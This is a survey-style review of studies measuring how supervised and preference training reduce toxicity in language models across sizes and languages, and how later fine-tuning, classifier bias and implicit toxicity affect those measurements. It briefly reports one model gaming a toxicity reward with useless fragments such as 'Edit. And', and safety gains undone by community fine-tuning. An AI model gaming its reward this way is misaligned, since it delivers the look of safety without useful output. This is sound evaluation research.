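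## Open models trained with one recipe at several sizes

Meta trained its smaller Chat models partly on replies from the 70B one, so the recipe changed along with the size. Some open suites allow a cleaner comparison, because their developers use the same data and method at every size and release the base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints. Outsiders can then score each stage. If S(n) is the toxicity of the SFT model with *n* parameters,

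B(n) − P(n) = [B(n) − S(n)] + [S(n) − P(n)]

The left bracket shows the reduction in toxicity from SFT, and the right bracket shows the further reduction from preference training. A study that tests only the base and final models can't separate the two, and may attribute both to preference training.

### Tulu 2 from 7B to 70B

The Allen Institute for AI made the Tulu 2 models from Meta's Llama 2 base models, using SFT and then DPO. Jain and colleagues scored both stages on PolygloToxicityPrompts. These averages cover English, German, French and Spanish:

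| Size | Base (Llama 2) | After SFT | After DPO | Absolute reduction, base to DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.271 | 0.087 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 65% |
| 13B | 0.298 | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.190 | 64% |
| 70B | not tested | not tested | 0.106 | – | – |

From 7B to 13B, the absolute reduction grows slightly because the base model's toxicity rises more than the tuned model's, but the relative reduction hardly changes. If the 70B base model were as toxic as the 13B one, its relative reduction would also be 64%.

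SFT accounts for most of the reduction. At 7B, SFT lowered average toxicity by 0.184, and DPO then raised it by 0.009. At 13B, SFT lowered it by 0.163, and DPO lowered it by a further 0.027. The difference in DPO's effect may have more to do with SFT than with DPO working better on larger models. Cohen's d, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.40 between the two SFT models and about 0.11 between the two DPO models, so DPO seems to have narrowed the gap that SFT left. One training run per size is too few to tell whether SFT would leave the same gap again.

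The share of prompts with at least one toxic completion in ten gives a different picture:

| Size | Base (Llama 2) | After SFT | After DPO | Absolute reduction, base to DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 48.1% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 38.6 points | 80% |
| 13B | 50.7% | 24.4% | 14.3% | 36.4 points | 72% |
| 70B | not tested | not tested | 10.4% | – | – |

On this measure the reduction shrinks from 7B to 13B, and DPO helps at both sizes.

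Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2 start from the same base models. On the same prompts, Llama 2-Chat's relative reduction in average toxicity grew from 66% at 7B to 74% at 13B, while Tulu 2's stayed at about 65%. The base scores are identical in the two comparisons, so the difference in trend must come from the tuned models. Whether the reduction grows with size can therefore depend on how the developer tunes the base models, or on chance differences between training runs.

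### The same preference data with different methods

Contextual AI trained the models in its Archangel suite on the same data with different methods. The models start from Llama 1 at 7B and 13B, with or without SFT, and use PPO, DPO or KTO, which learns from replies individually labelled good or bad. Jain and colleagues found that the choice of method made little difference to toxicity (d below 0.1). The same was true of a set of roughly 1B-parameter models. The researchers suggest that the preference data may matter more than the method.

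The Archangel models' scores support this. The models had all been through preference training, but their average toxicity on English prompts ranged from 0.266 to 0.292, close to the average of 0.281 for all base models in the study. The toxicity of their completions also correlated with the toxicity of the prompts at 0.68, compared with 0.71 for the Pythia base models and only 0.32 for Tulu 2. Without scores for the Llama 1 base models on these prompts, the exact reduction is unknown, but it was probably small.

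### General-purpose preference data

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Pythia at 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama 7B, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. All the PPO runs used the same 6B reward model, which identified the preferred reply in 69% of held-out pairs.

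They tested the models on about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that readily provoke toxic text and another 1,200 non-toxic ones. Expected maximum toxicity over five completions rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible, varied between models and was probably within the margin of error. The result was similar when they used the system prompt to request toxic and rude language.

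The preference data are a likely explanation. Perspective API rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred replies therefore includes some training on toxic text, and the comparisons contain only a weak signal against it. If toxicity in the two replies were independent, exactly one reply would be toxic in about 13% of pairs, and the toxic reply would be the rejected one in only 61% of those pairs. The other 87% of pairs would give the model no direct evidence that people prefer civil text.

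Training did raise the share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with, from less than 40% to more than 80%. It also made their outputs more predictable, which might help explain the odd result for Tulu 2 at 7B. If a model's ten completions become more alike, the worst of them can become less toxic even when the average does not.

The recipe's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, varied with model size. It was 50 times lower at 6.9B than at 1.4B for SFT, and 200 times lower for PPO. This difference would make a trend with size hard to interpret, but toxicity barely changed at any size. Li and colleagues expect similar results in larger models, though they tested none above 7B.

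### Rewarding non-toxic text directly

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used PPO to train six models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama 3.2 families, with 70M to 1B parameters, to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A RoBERTa classifier scored each continuation for toxicity, and less toxic continuations received a higher reward, with the usual KL penalty. Strictly, this is not preference training, because nobody compared outputs, but RLHF commonly uses the same algorithm.

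Before training, between 12% and 26% of the models' continuations of a fixed set of high-risk prompts were toxic. By the end of training, the figure was 2% or less for most of the models.

Pythia-1B in this study and Pythia-1.4B in the previous one are close in size and were pretrained on the same data, but one became far less toxic and the other hardly changed. The studies used different prompts and measures, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the training target can matter more than size, at least for small models.

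The 2% figure may be somewhat too low, because the classifier that supplied the reward also seems to have scored the test. Pythia-70M reached almost 0% early in training but also moved unusually far from its starting point. Bou and colleagues read samples to check that the models' text still made sense. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on a poorly estimated version of the reward, and it began answering toxic prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no insults but are useless.

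A toxicity reward does not guarantee a large reduction either. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used one to train two Pythia models that had already been through SFT. They report these results on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model | Measure | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Average toxicity | 0.157 | 0.131 | 17% |
| 70M | Toxicity probability | 12.38% | 6.71% | 46% |
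| 410M | Average toxicity | 0.255 | 0.219 | 14% |
| 410M | Toxicity probability | 23.65% | 22.16% | 6% |

The method reduced toxicity probability much more in the smaller model, but the relative reductions in average toxicity were similar. The absolute reduction in average toxicity was larger in the 410M model (0.036 compared with 0.026).

Toxicity fell steeply in all of Bou and colleagues' models, including Pythia-410M, so the weak result at 410M does not seem to be due to model size. The training text is a more likely reason. Joselowitz and colleagues trained on a small set of Jigsaw comments and tested on RealToxicityPrompts, whereas Bou and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts for both. A good reward may reduce toxicity only slightly if the training prompts are few or differ from the test prompts.

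### Safety preference data and violation rates

In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) used preference data collected specifically for safety to train Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7B. One version used ordinary DPO, and another used online DPO, in which the model writes new replies during training and a reward model ranks them to make new preference pairs.

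Two safety classifiers judged the models' replies to three sets of harmful requests. The paper calls the result a toxicity rate, but it is a violation rate, so polite help with a crime counts too. The table gives the average over all the tests and both classifiers:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.1% | 28.0% | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.4% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 22.6% |
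| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 22.4% | 10.8% | 4.8% |

For Llama 2, the reduction is smaller at 13B than at 7B. Ordinary DPO lowered the violation rate from the base model by 15.4 points at 7B and 12.7 at 13B, and online DPO lowered it by 24.0 points at 7B and 15.8 at 13B. The reward model for online DPO had 7B parameters in every run, which may have limited the reduction at 13B.

Model family made more difference than size. The relative reduction from ordinary DPO was 59% for Qwen2.5-7B, 37% for Llama 2 7B and 33% for Llama 2 13B. The measured rates also depend on the classifier. On one set of requests, one classifier labeled 35% of the Llama 2 7B base model's replies unsafe and the other labeled 68% unsafe.

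Combining studies would not give a valid size series for other model families. For example, Hawkins and colleagues tested 2B models from Google's Gemma family and Jain and colleagues tested a tuned 7B Gemma model, but they used different prompts, classifiers and measures. Jain and colleagues also scored the tuned OLMo-7B, at 0.217, but not its base model or any other OLMo size.

### How much of the reduction survives further fine-tuning

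Many people fine-tune an open model again before using it, and this can undo much of the developer's work. Hawkins and colleagues measured toxicity rates for four models before and after the developer's tuning. They then trained the tuned models on Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

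| Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | After Dolly | Share of the reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | more than all |

Llama-2-7B kept all of its toxicity reduction, which was the smallest of the four in both absolute and relative terms. The two models that lost most of their reduction were still slightly less toxic than their base versions, unlike Gemma-2B.

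Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may undo the models' safety training, which should move their toxicity back towards the base model's. Or the models may pick up the patterns of the new data, which should make different models about equally toxic. The results fit the second explanation somewhat better, though six models are too few to settle the question. Gemma-2B had the least toxic base model but was the most toxic after fine-tuning on Dolly, while Llama-2-7B had the most toxic base model and ended up the least toxic. Including two of Microsoft's Phi models, toxicity rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before fine-tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it.

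If further fine-tuning brings models to a similar level of toxicity, it could erase a size trend in the tuned models. The remaining reduction at each size would then depend mainly on the base model's toxicity. The experiment cannot test this because it includes only one size from each model generation.

The toxicity of models that other people have fine-tuned and shared is also hard to predict. A Gemma-2B model for customer support had a toxicity rate of 2.4%, about twice that of the model it came from. An "uncensored" Llama-2-7B reached 10.0%, slightly above the base model. Yet a Gemma-2-2B model altered to refuse less often stayed at 0.8%. None of the shared models in the study came with published safety results.

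As with Llama-2-7B, the size of the original reduction depends on the test. For Llama 3.1 8B, Hawkins and colleagues' rates give a relative reduction of 47%. Zhang and colleagues compared the same two checkpoints and found that toxicity probability fell from 98.75% to 62.79% on toxic prompts (a 36% relative reduction) and from 20.33% to 2.58% on non-toxic ones (87%). Their description of this measure is unclear, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, the reduction varies far more across these tests than it does between the 7B and 13B sizes of Tulu 2 or Llama 2-Chat.

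### Running a comparison

A reader with access to the weights can run a comparison like this:

1. Choose a suite with base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints at three or more sizes. Check whether the data, learning rate, number of passes, KL penalty and reward model were the same at each size, and list any differences beside the results.
2. If the preference data are public, run a toxicity classifier on the preferred and rejected replies. If the two toxicity rates are close, training on those data will probably do little to reduce toxicity at any size.
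3. Generate and score outputs from every checkpoint under the same conditions, with a classifier that played no part in training, and count refusals.
4. Publish B(n), S(n) and P(n) for each size, and calculate the reductions from SFT and from preference training separately.
5. Repeat the tuning with a new random seed for at least one size, which is affordable with small models such as Pythia.
6. If users will fine-tune the model again, do the same fine-tuning at each size and measure toxicity once more.

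With three sizes, three checkpoints per size and 5,000 prompts, step 3 requires 450,000 outputs at ten completions per prompt, or 90,000 at two.

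## Toxicity reduction in languages other than English

Developers collect most of their preference data in English, but people use the models in many other languages. Preference training in English usually lowers toxicity in those languages too, though by less in some than in others. Few studies compare base and preference-trained models at more than one size outside English, and their results conflict, so it is unclear whether the reduction transfers better in larger models.

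### Toxicity by language

On PolygloToxicityPrompts, Jain and colleagues compared multilingual models in all 17 languages. Average toxicity was lowest in Russian and Dutch and high in Hindi and Czech for every model. They suspect that models see little Hindi in pretraining and get no safety training in it. They also grouped the languages by how much text and data is available in each:

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
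|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity rises as language resources fall. All three models are more toxic in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group, but the difference is small for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and BLOOMZ's toxicity does not rise steadily from group to group. The low-resource group also appears to contain only Indonesian, which has far more text online than most of the world's languages.

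In that group, BLOOMZ's toxicity score rises from 0.163 at 560M parameters to 0.222 at 7.1B, but the 1.7B model has the highest score, 0.230. In the medium-resource languages, the score rises only from 0.157 to 0.169.

These results do not show an effect of RLHF, because BLOOMZ is the base model BLOOM fine-tuned on many tasks written as instructions, without human comparisons or a reward model. Its scores are values of S(n), the toxicity after supervised fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues did not score BLOOM itself or a preference-trained version, so B(n) and P(n) are missing. The rise could come from the base models, the fine-tuning or the very short outputs of the smallest model.

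Swallow, another instruction-tuned family, shows the opposite trend. Its models are versions of Llama 2 adapted to Japanese, and their average toxicity on Japanese prompts falls slightly with size, from 0.159 at 7B to 0.153 at 13B and 0.145 at 70B.

### English-only DPO, tested in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, directly tested whether preference training in English reduces toxicity in other languages. They used DPO to train six multilingual or mainly English models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and then tested the models on RTP-LX, which has about 1,000 prompts per language. Most of these are professional translations from RealToxicityPrompts, and the rest are handwritten prompts about local forms of toxicity.

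The table gives each model's toxicity probability over 25 completions, averaged over 17 languages including English.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% | 77% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% | 73% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% | 61% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% | 57% |
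| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% | 66% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% | 59% |

Toxicity fell a lot in every model, even though 16 of the 17 languages were absent from the preference data. English makes up only a seventeenth of each average, so it cannot account for much of the fall.

The reduction is smaller in the larger models, including within the BLOOM family, but the training method also changed with size. Li and colleagues updated every parameter of the two smallest models. For the 7B and 8B models, they used QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, and trained less than 2% of the parameters. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B with QLoRA, it stayed more toxic than after full training, so the drop from 86% to 71% could come from the method alone. Higher learning rates also removed more toxicity from mGPT but made its text less fluent.

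Transfer also varied between languages. In mGPT, expected maximum toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and German, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Of the 17 languages, these four have the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

### Shared multilingual features

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the transfer, based on the feed-forward layers that make up much of a language model. The output of such a layer can be written as a sum over its neurons:

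output = Σⱼ aⱼ · vⱼ, with aⱼ = f(kⱼ · x)

Here x is the model's internal representation of the text so far. The key vector kⱼ determines which inputs activate neuron *j*, f is a fixed function, and aⱼ is the resulting activation. The value vector vⱼ makes certain tokens more likely when the neuron is active. If a neuron responds to hostile text in several languages and promotes insults in those languages, suppressing it with English data should reduce toxicity in all of them.

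Li and colleagues looked for such neurons in mGPT by training a simple classifier on English comments to recognise toxicity from the model's activations. They took the 100 value vectors most closely aligned with the classifier's toxic direction and kept the 36 whose neurons were active after toxic English prompts. Several of these each promote words about one subject, such as sex or corruption, in many languages, though others have no obvious toxic theme.

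They then manually lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, which cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content made the model finish harmless openings such as "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO, the average activation of the 36 neurons fell in every language.

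The intervention is good evidence that these neurons contribute to toxic output in several languages. It doesn't show that suppressing them accounts for all of DPO's effect, and it was done on only one model, with 1.3B parameters. A larger model might share more features between languages, which would help transfer, or it might have enough capacity to keep separate features for each language. No study in this literature seems to have tested which of these happens.

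To measure how closely a language matches English inside the model, Li and colleagues tested how often they could use a sentence's internal representation to pick out its English translation from a list. Languages with better matches had larger percentage reductions in toxicity, with correlations of 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 for BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 for BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B.

### Which training transfers, and to which languages

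*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) used the same English preference pairs on four models that their developers had already tuned. On RTP-LX in 16 languages other than English, DPO lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.541 to 0.318 in Aya 23 8B and from 0.539 to 0.341 in Llama 3.1 8B, but by much less in Gemma 2 9B.

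Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred, non-toxic continuations raised toxicity in all four models, to 0.576 in Aya 23 and 0.566 in Llama 3.1. DPO training used the same prompts and preferred continuations, so it seems to have worked because it also contrasted them with toxic text.

The match between languages predicted transfer less well in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments, where the expected relationship appeared only for Gemma 2 9B. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, predicted transfer more consistently, with a moderate correlation in every model except the two Aya models. Dutch benefited strongly in mGPT but little on average in these models. A language that benefits strongly in one model may therefore not do so in another.

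Some of the apparent reduction in toxicity can come from a model switching languages. In one example, Llama 3.1 continues a German prompt with toxic text before DPO and with harmless text in another language afterwards. DPO made Llama 3.1 switch languages more often. The Aya models kept to the prompt's language as often after DPO as before, so their lower toxicity has another cause.

### Refusal training at 8B and 70B

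A more recent study covers a wider range of sizes but a different skill, refusing dangerous requests. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from Llama models at 8B and 70B that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. They then restored refusals with DPO, using either 2,889 English pairs or 34,668 pairs spread evenly over 12 European languages. The table gives the share of harmful replies, averaged over the 12 languages:

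| Size | Before DPO | After English-only DPO | After 12-language DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 70B | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

Training on English alone did slightly better than training on the multilingual data at 8B, with a twelfth as many pairs, but much worse at 70B. The gap at 70B comes mostly from six languages that the study classes as low-resource, where harmful replies averaged 9.1% and reached 19.8% in Slovenian. The 8B model averaged 3.3% in the same six. On these figures, English safety training carries over to other languages less well in the larger model.

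The language of the replies suggests a different reading. After English-only training, the 8B model probably often switched to English, the language in which it had learned to refuse. It answered in the language of the question only 47% of the time in those six languages, and 23% of the time in Slovak, while the 70B model did so more than 99% of the time. A refusal in English counts as a safe reply, but it shows little about whether the model can refuse in Slovak, and a Slovak speaker may not be able to read it.

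Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested the 8B models on the two toxicity sets and scored the replies with safety classifiers. On RTP-LX, the share of harmful replies fell from 18.1% to 1.0% after training on English-only data and to 2.2% after training on all 12 languages. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, it fell from 19.3% to 3.0% in both cases. They report no 70B results for either set, so it is unclear whether the reversal seen with dangerous requests extends to toxic text.

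The starting models also complicate a comparison by size, because neither is a base model and they were modified in different ways. The 70B model is an edited Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the 8B model is NeuralDaredevil, a separate community model.

The unaltered chat models show the opposite trend. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, harmful replies averaged 2.0% in the six high-resource languages and 18.5% in the six low-resource ones. For the 70B version, the averages were 1.6% and 4.4%. Qwen2.5 was similar, with averages, calculated from the figures for each language, of 5.7% and 16.6% at 7B and 2.8% and 3.7% at 14B. Larger chat models thus seem safer in low-resource languages. Without base models for comparison, however, it is impossible to tell whether safety training transfers better in larger models or whether they are just better at languages such as Latvian and Slovenian.

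### Prompts and classifiers in different languages

Comparing reductions between languages requires prompts that are equally provocative in each, which are hard to produce because translation can change how toxic a prompt is. *Aya Model* (2024), the paper on Aya 101, describes translating English prompts chosen for being non-toxic. Perspective API rated only 0.3% of the originals as toxic, but consistently rated more of the translations as toxic in some languages than in others. Word order also differs between languages, so the first half of an English sentence may not contain the same content as the first half of its Korean equivalent.

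Naturally occurring prompts avoid this, and they drew more toxicity from multilingual models than RTP-LX did, probably because they are longer. But PolygloToxicityPrompts also contains machine translations, concentrated in nine of its languages, including Czech, Dutch, Korean and Indonesian, where they make up about 32% of the prompts on average. The translations' toxicity scores were similar to those of the originals but not interchangeable with them (correlation of 0.725).

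The classifier's accuracy also varies by language. *Toxic Bias* (2023) argues that Perspective overestimates the toxicity of German text. It cites a study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which found German and Portuguese messages more toxic than English ones. According to Jain and colleagues, Perspective uses a separate model for each of those two languages, so part of that difference could come from the classifier.

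Suppose a classifier flags a share *t* of toxic texts and a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true toxicity rate is *p*, the measured rate is

measured rate = f + (t − f) · p

Now suppose training cuts the true rate from 30% to 10% in two languages, a relative reduction of 67% in both:

| | t | f | Measured before | Measured after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 90% | 2% | 28.4% | 10.8% | 62% |
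| Second language | 60% | 10% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 40% |

Training would appear to transfer poorly to the second language even though it worked equally well in both. Comparing model sizes within one language is safer. If *t* and *f* are the same at every size, the measured absolute reduction is the true one multiplied by (t − f), so it rises or falls with size as the true reduction does. The relative reduction can still mislead if the base models' toxicity changes with size.

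Translating all the outputs into English and using an English classifier doesn't solve the problem, because translation systems can add or hide toxic content, as Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*. The choice of tools is also about to narrow. Perspective covers the 17 languages in these studies, while alternatives such as HateBERT work only in English. There are hardly any such toxicity measurements for languages that Perspective never supported, which include most of those with little text online.

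### Base and preference-trained pairs at two sizes

Two comparisons, one of Llama 2 and one of Gemma 2, use the developers' own base and tuned models at two sizes and report results for other languages separately from English. Google tuned Gemma 2 with both SFT and RLHF. The Llama 2 figures are average toxicity on PolygloToxicityPrompts, and the Gemma 2 figures are expected maximum toxicity on RTP-LX, so only the trends can be compared.

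| Family | Languages | Smaller pair | Larger pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, 7B and 13B | Italian | 0.256 to 0.101 (61% reduction) | 0.286 to 0.085 (70%) |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 16 languages | 0.555 to 0.398 (28%) | 0.597 to 0.481 (19%) |

Llama 2-Chat's reduction in Italian grows with model size, much as it does in the group of four languages that includes English, where it rises from 66% to 74%. The reduction is four or five points smaller in Italian at both sizes, so it doesn't clearly transfer better in the larger model. But the Llama 2-Chat models' toxicity is again close to zero, with only 1.2% of the Italian prompts producing a toxic completion at 7B and 0.9% at 13B. Tulu 2's reduction in Italian also grows with size, from 52% to 58%.

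For Gemma 2 the reduction shrinks with size, but the 2B result is doubtful. On a separate set of harmless sentences, the share of the 2B model's continuations that were entirely in the prompt's language fell from 83% to 54% after tuning, while the 9B model's share stayed at about 80%. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted only completions in the right language. If the shares were similar on the toxic prompts, the maximum for each prompt would have been taken over about 14 completions for the tuned 2B model and about 21 for its base model. Having fewer completions would by itself lower the tuned model's expected maximum toxicity. Google also pretrained the 9B model on four times as much text as the 2B model, so size is not the only difference between them.

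Comparisons of base and tuned models at a single size show that developers' tuning does not always reduce toxicity in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B's toxicity outside English rose slightly after tuning, from 0.517 to 0.539 on the same test. Zephyr 7B, which Hugging Face made from Mistral 7B with mainly English preference data, was 19% less toxic than its base model in the four-language group but 6% more toxic in Italian.

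No published comparison outside English covers base and preference-trained models at three sizes, and none includes a pair above 13B. For Llama 2, Italian is the only language with a separate trend. No low-resource language has pairs at two sizes with the same training method. The easiest way to add a third size would be to score the Llama 2 70B base model on the Italian prompts, because Jain and colleagues have already tested the 70B Chat model on them.

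## Implicit toxicity that remains after preference training

A lower toxicity score means that a model writes less of the text the classifier recognises, which is mostly overt abuse. Implicit toxicity, such as insinuation or stereotyping without offensive words, may not fall with the score, and the difference between overt and implicit toxicity may depend on model size.

These invented sentences show how implicit toxicity differs from overt abuse, from a factual mention of abuse and from a refusal:

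| Kind of text | Example | Harmful? | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt abuse | "The new neighbours are filthy idiots." | Yes | High |
| Implicit toxicity | "The new neighbours are foreign, so lock your shed." | Yes | Low |
| Factual mention | "Someone called the new neighbours filthy idiots, and they complained to the council." | No | Medium or high |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not comment on the neighbours." | No | Low |

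A classifier that relies on offensive words scores an insinuation as harmless, as it would a refusal, and may score a factual report as toxic, as it would an insult. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, attributes both kinds of error partly to detectors that rely too much on mentions of minority groups.

### When toxicity changes form

Let E be the share of outputs with overt abuse and I the share with implicit toxicity only. If the classifier detects a share d_E of the first kind and d_I of the second, then, ignoring false alarms,

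measured toxicity rate = d_E · E + d_I · I

Suppose preference training removes most of a model's overt abuse, but some of it returns as insinuation. Suppose also that a toxicity classifier detects 86% of overt abuse and 3% of implicit toxicity. These rates are close to those that *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reports for Perspective API.

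| | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt abuse | 20% | 2% | 90% |
| Implicit toxicity only | 10% | 20% | −100% |
| All toxic outputs | 30% | 22% | 27% |
| Outputs the classifier flags | 17.5% | 2.3% | 87% |

The classifier reports a reduction of 87%, although the share of toxic outputs falls by only 27%.

### What classifiers miss

Wen and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to write toxic replies without using offensive words. It replied to messages from BAD, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots. Three annotators labelled each reply, and 57% counted as toxic. The table gives the share of toxic texts that each classifier labelled non-toxic, with two older datasets for comparison.

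| Classifier | Overtly offensive tweets | ToxiGen statements | GPT-3.5 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 14% | 72% | 97% |
| OpenAI moderation | 73% | 68% | 97% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen | 14% | 34% | 75% |
| RoBERTa trained on BAD | 2% | 21% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 as a judge | 6% | 9% | 58% |

All five classifiers missed more than half of the toxic replies. Llama 2-Chat's near-zero ToxiGen scores came from the same type of classifier as the one in the third row, so they do not rule out implicit toxicity. OpenAI's service also missed most of the overtly offensive tweets, so subtlety is not the only reason for its misses. None of these figures measures how often a tuned model writes such replies without being asked, because Wen and colleagues requested them.

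Wen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to write implicitly toxic replies. The share of toxic replies that classifiers missed rose steadily from 1.3B to 13B parameters. They suggest that larger models learn more of the figurative language and background knowledge that insinuation depends on. Because these models were trained to be implicitly toxic, larger models may behave differently after ordinary preference training.

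One of their control experiments is more relevant to measuring a reduction in toxicity. They trained the 13B model only to get a low toxicity score from the BAD classifier. Human annotators judged 54% of its replies toxic before training and 21% after, a relative reduction of 61%. But the average share of toxic replies that the five classifiers missed rose from 77% to 86%, so they would have flagged toxic text in 12.6% of all replies before training and 2.9% after, a relative reduction of 77%. Most of the improvement was real, but the classifiers would have overstated the relative reduction by 16 percentage points. The gap may be smaller for an ordinary model, since this one had already learned to write implicitly toxic text.

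Classifiers can detect more implicit toxicity when their training data includes examples of it. Wen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on BAD and about 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies from their models. It caught 82% of the toxic GPT-3.5 replies, compared with 36% for the classifier trained on BAD alone. The added training data included GPT-3.5 replies, so the classifier may do less well on text from other models.

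### Covert prejudice against a dialect

Stereotypes can also affect how a model describes people even when the prompt doesn't mention their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this in 12 models with matched guise probing. They gave each model tweets in African American English or Standardized American English, each followed by words such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities of 37 adjectives as the next word between the dialects. One set of tweets had 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and the other had unrelated tweets in each dialect.

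For the paired tweets, the association between an adjective *x* and African American English is

q(x) = average of log[ p(x | African American English) / p(x | Standardized American English) ]

Stereotype strength is the average q for adjectives that a 1933 study recorded as stereotypes of African Americans, minus the average q for the other adjectives. A strength of 0.187 means that the dialect raises the probability of the stereotypical adjectives by about 21% relative to the others. To measure overt prejudice, the researchers replaced the tweets with the words "black" and "white", used to describe a person.

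GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named the race, the strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

Larger models show less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice, according to the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It gives the strength of the prejudice for each model except GPT-4.

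| Model | Size | Covert strength | Overt strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 120M | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | 350M | 0.090 | −0.040 |
| GPT-2 | 770M | 0.105 | −0.006 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6B | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 130M | 0.118 | −0.058 |
| RoBERTa | 360M | 0.166 | −0.090 |
| T5 | 60M | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| T5 | 220M | 0.074 | −0.002 |
| T5 | 770M | 0.073 | −0.011 |
| T5 | 2.8B | 0.113 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3, no human feedback | 175B | 0.153 | 0.135 |
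| GPT-3.5, human feedback | 175B | 0.187 | −0.119 |

(The preprint prints RoBERTa's sizes as 1.3 and 3.6 million, apparently a slip.)

The evidence for the size trend is weaker than the conclusion suggests. GPT-3.5 is the only model in the size analysis with more than 10B parameters, and the only one trained with human feedback. GPT-3, which lacked that training, shows stronger overt prejudice than any of the smaller models. The low overt prejudice at the largest size therefore probably comes from training with human feedback. Within the T5 and RoBERTa families, larger models show stronger covert prejudice and weaker overt prejudice, but GPT-2 has no clear trend in either. None of these results suggests that size alone removes covert prejudice.

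Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the strength of overt prejudice fell from 0.135 to −0.119, a statistically significant change. The strength of covert prejudice rose from 0.153 to 0.187, which was not significant. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.10 for the covert change, so human feedback could have lowered covert prejudice slightly or raised it considerably. The gap between the two widened from 0.018 to 0.306, mostly because overt prejudice fell.

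This comparison covers only one model size. GPT-3.5 also belongs to a later generation, so human feedback may not be the only difference. The test measures the probabilities of adjectives, so its results cannot be added to a toxicity rate.

### Replications and newer models

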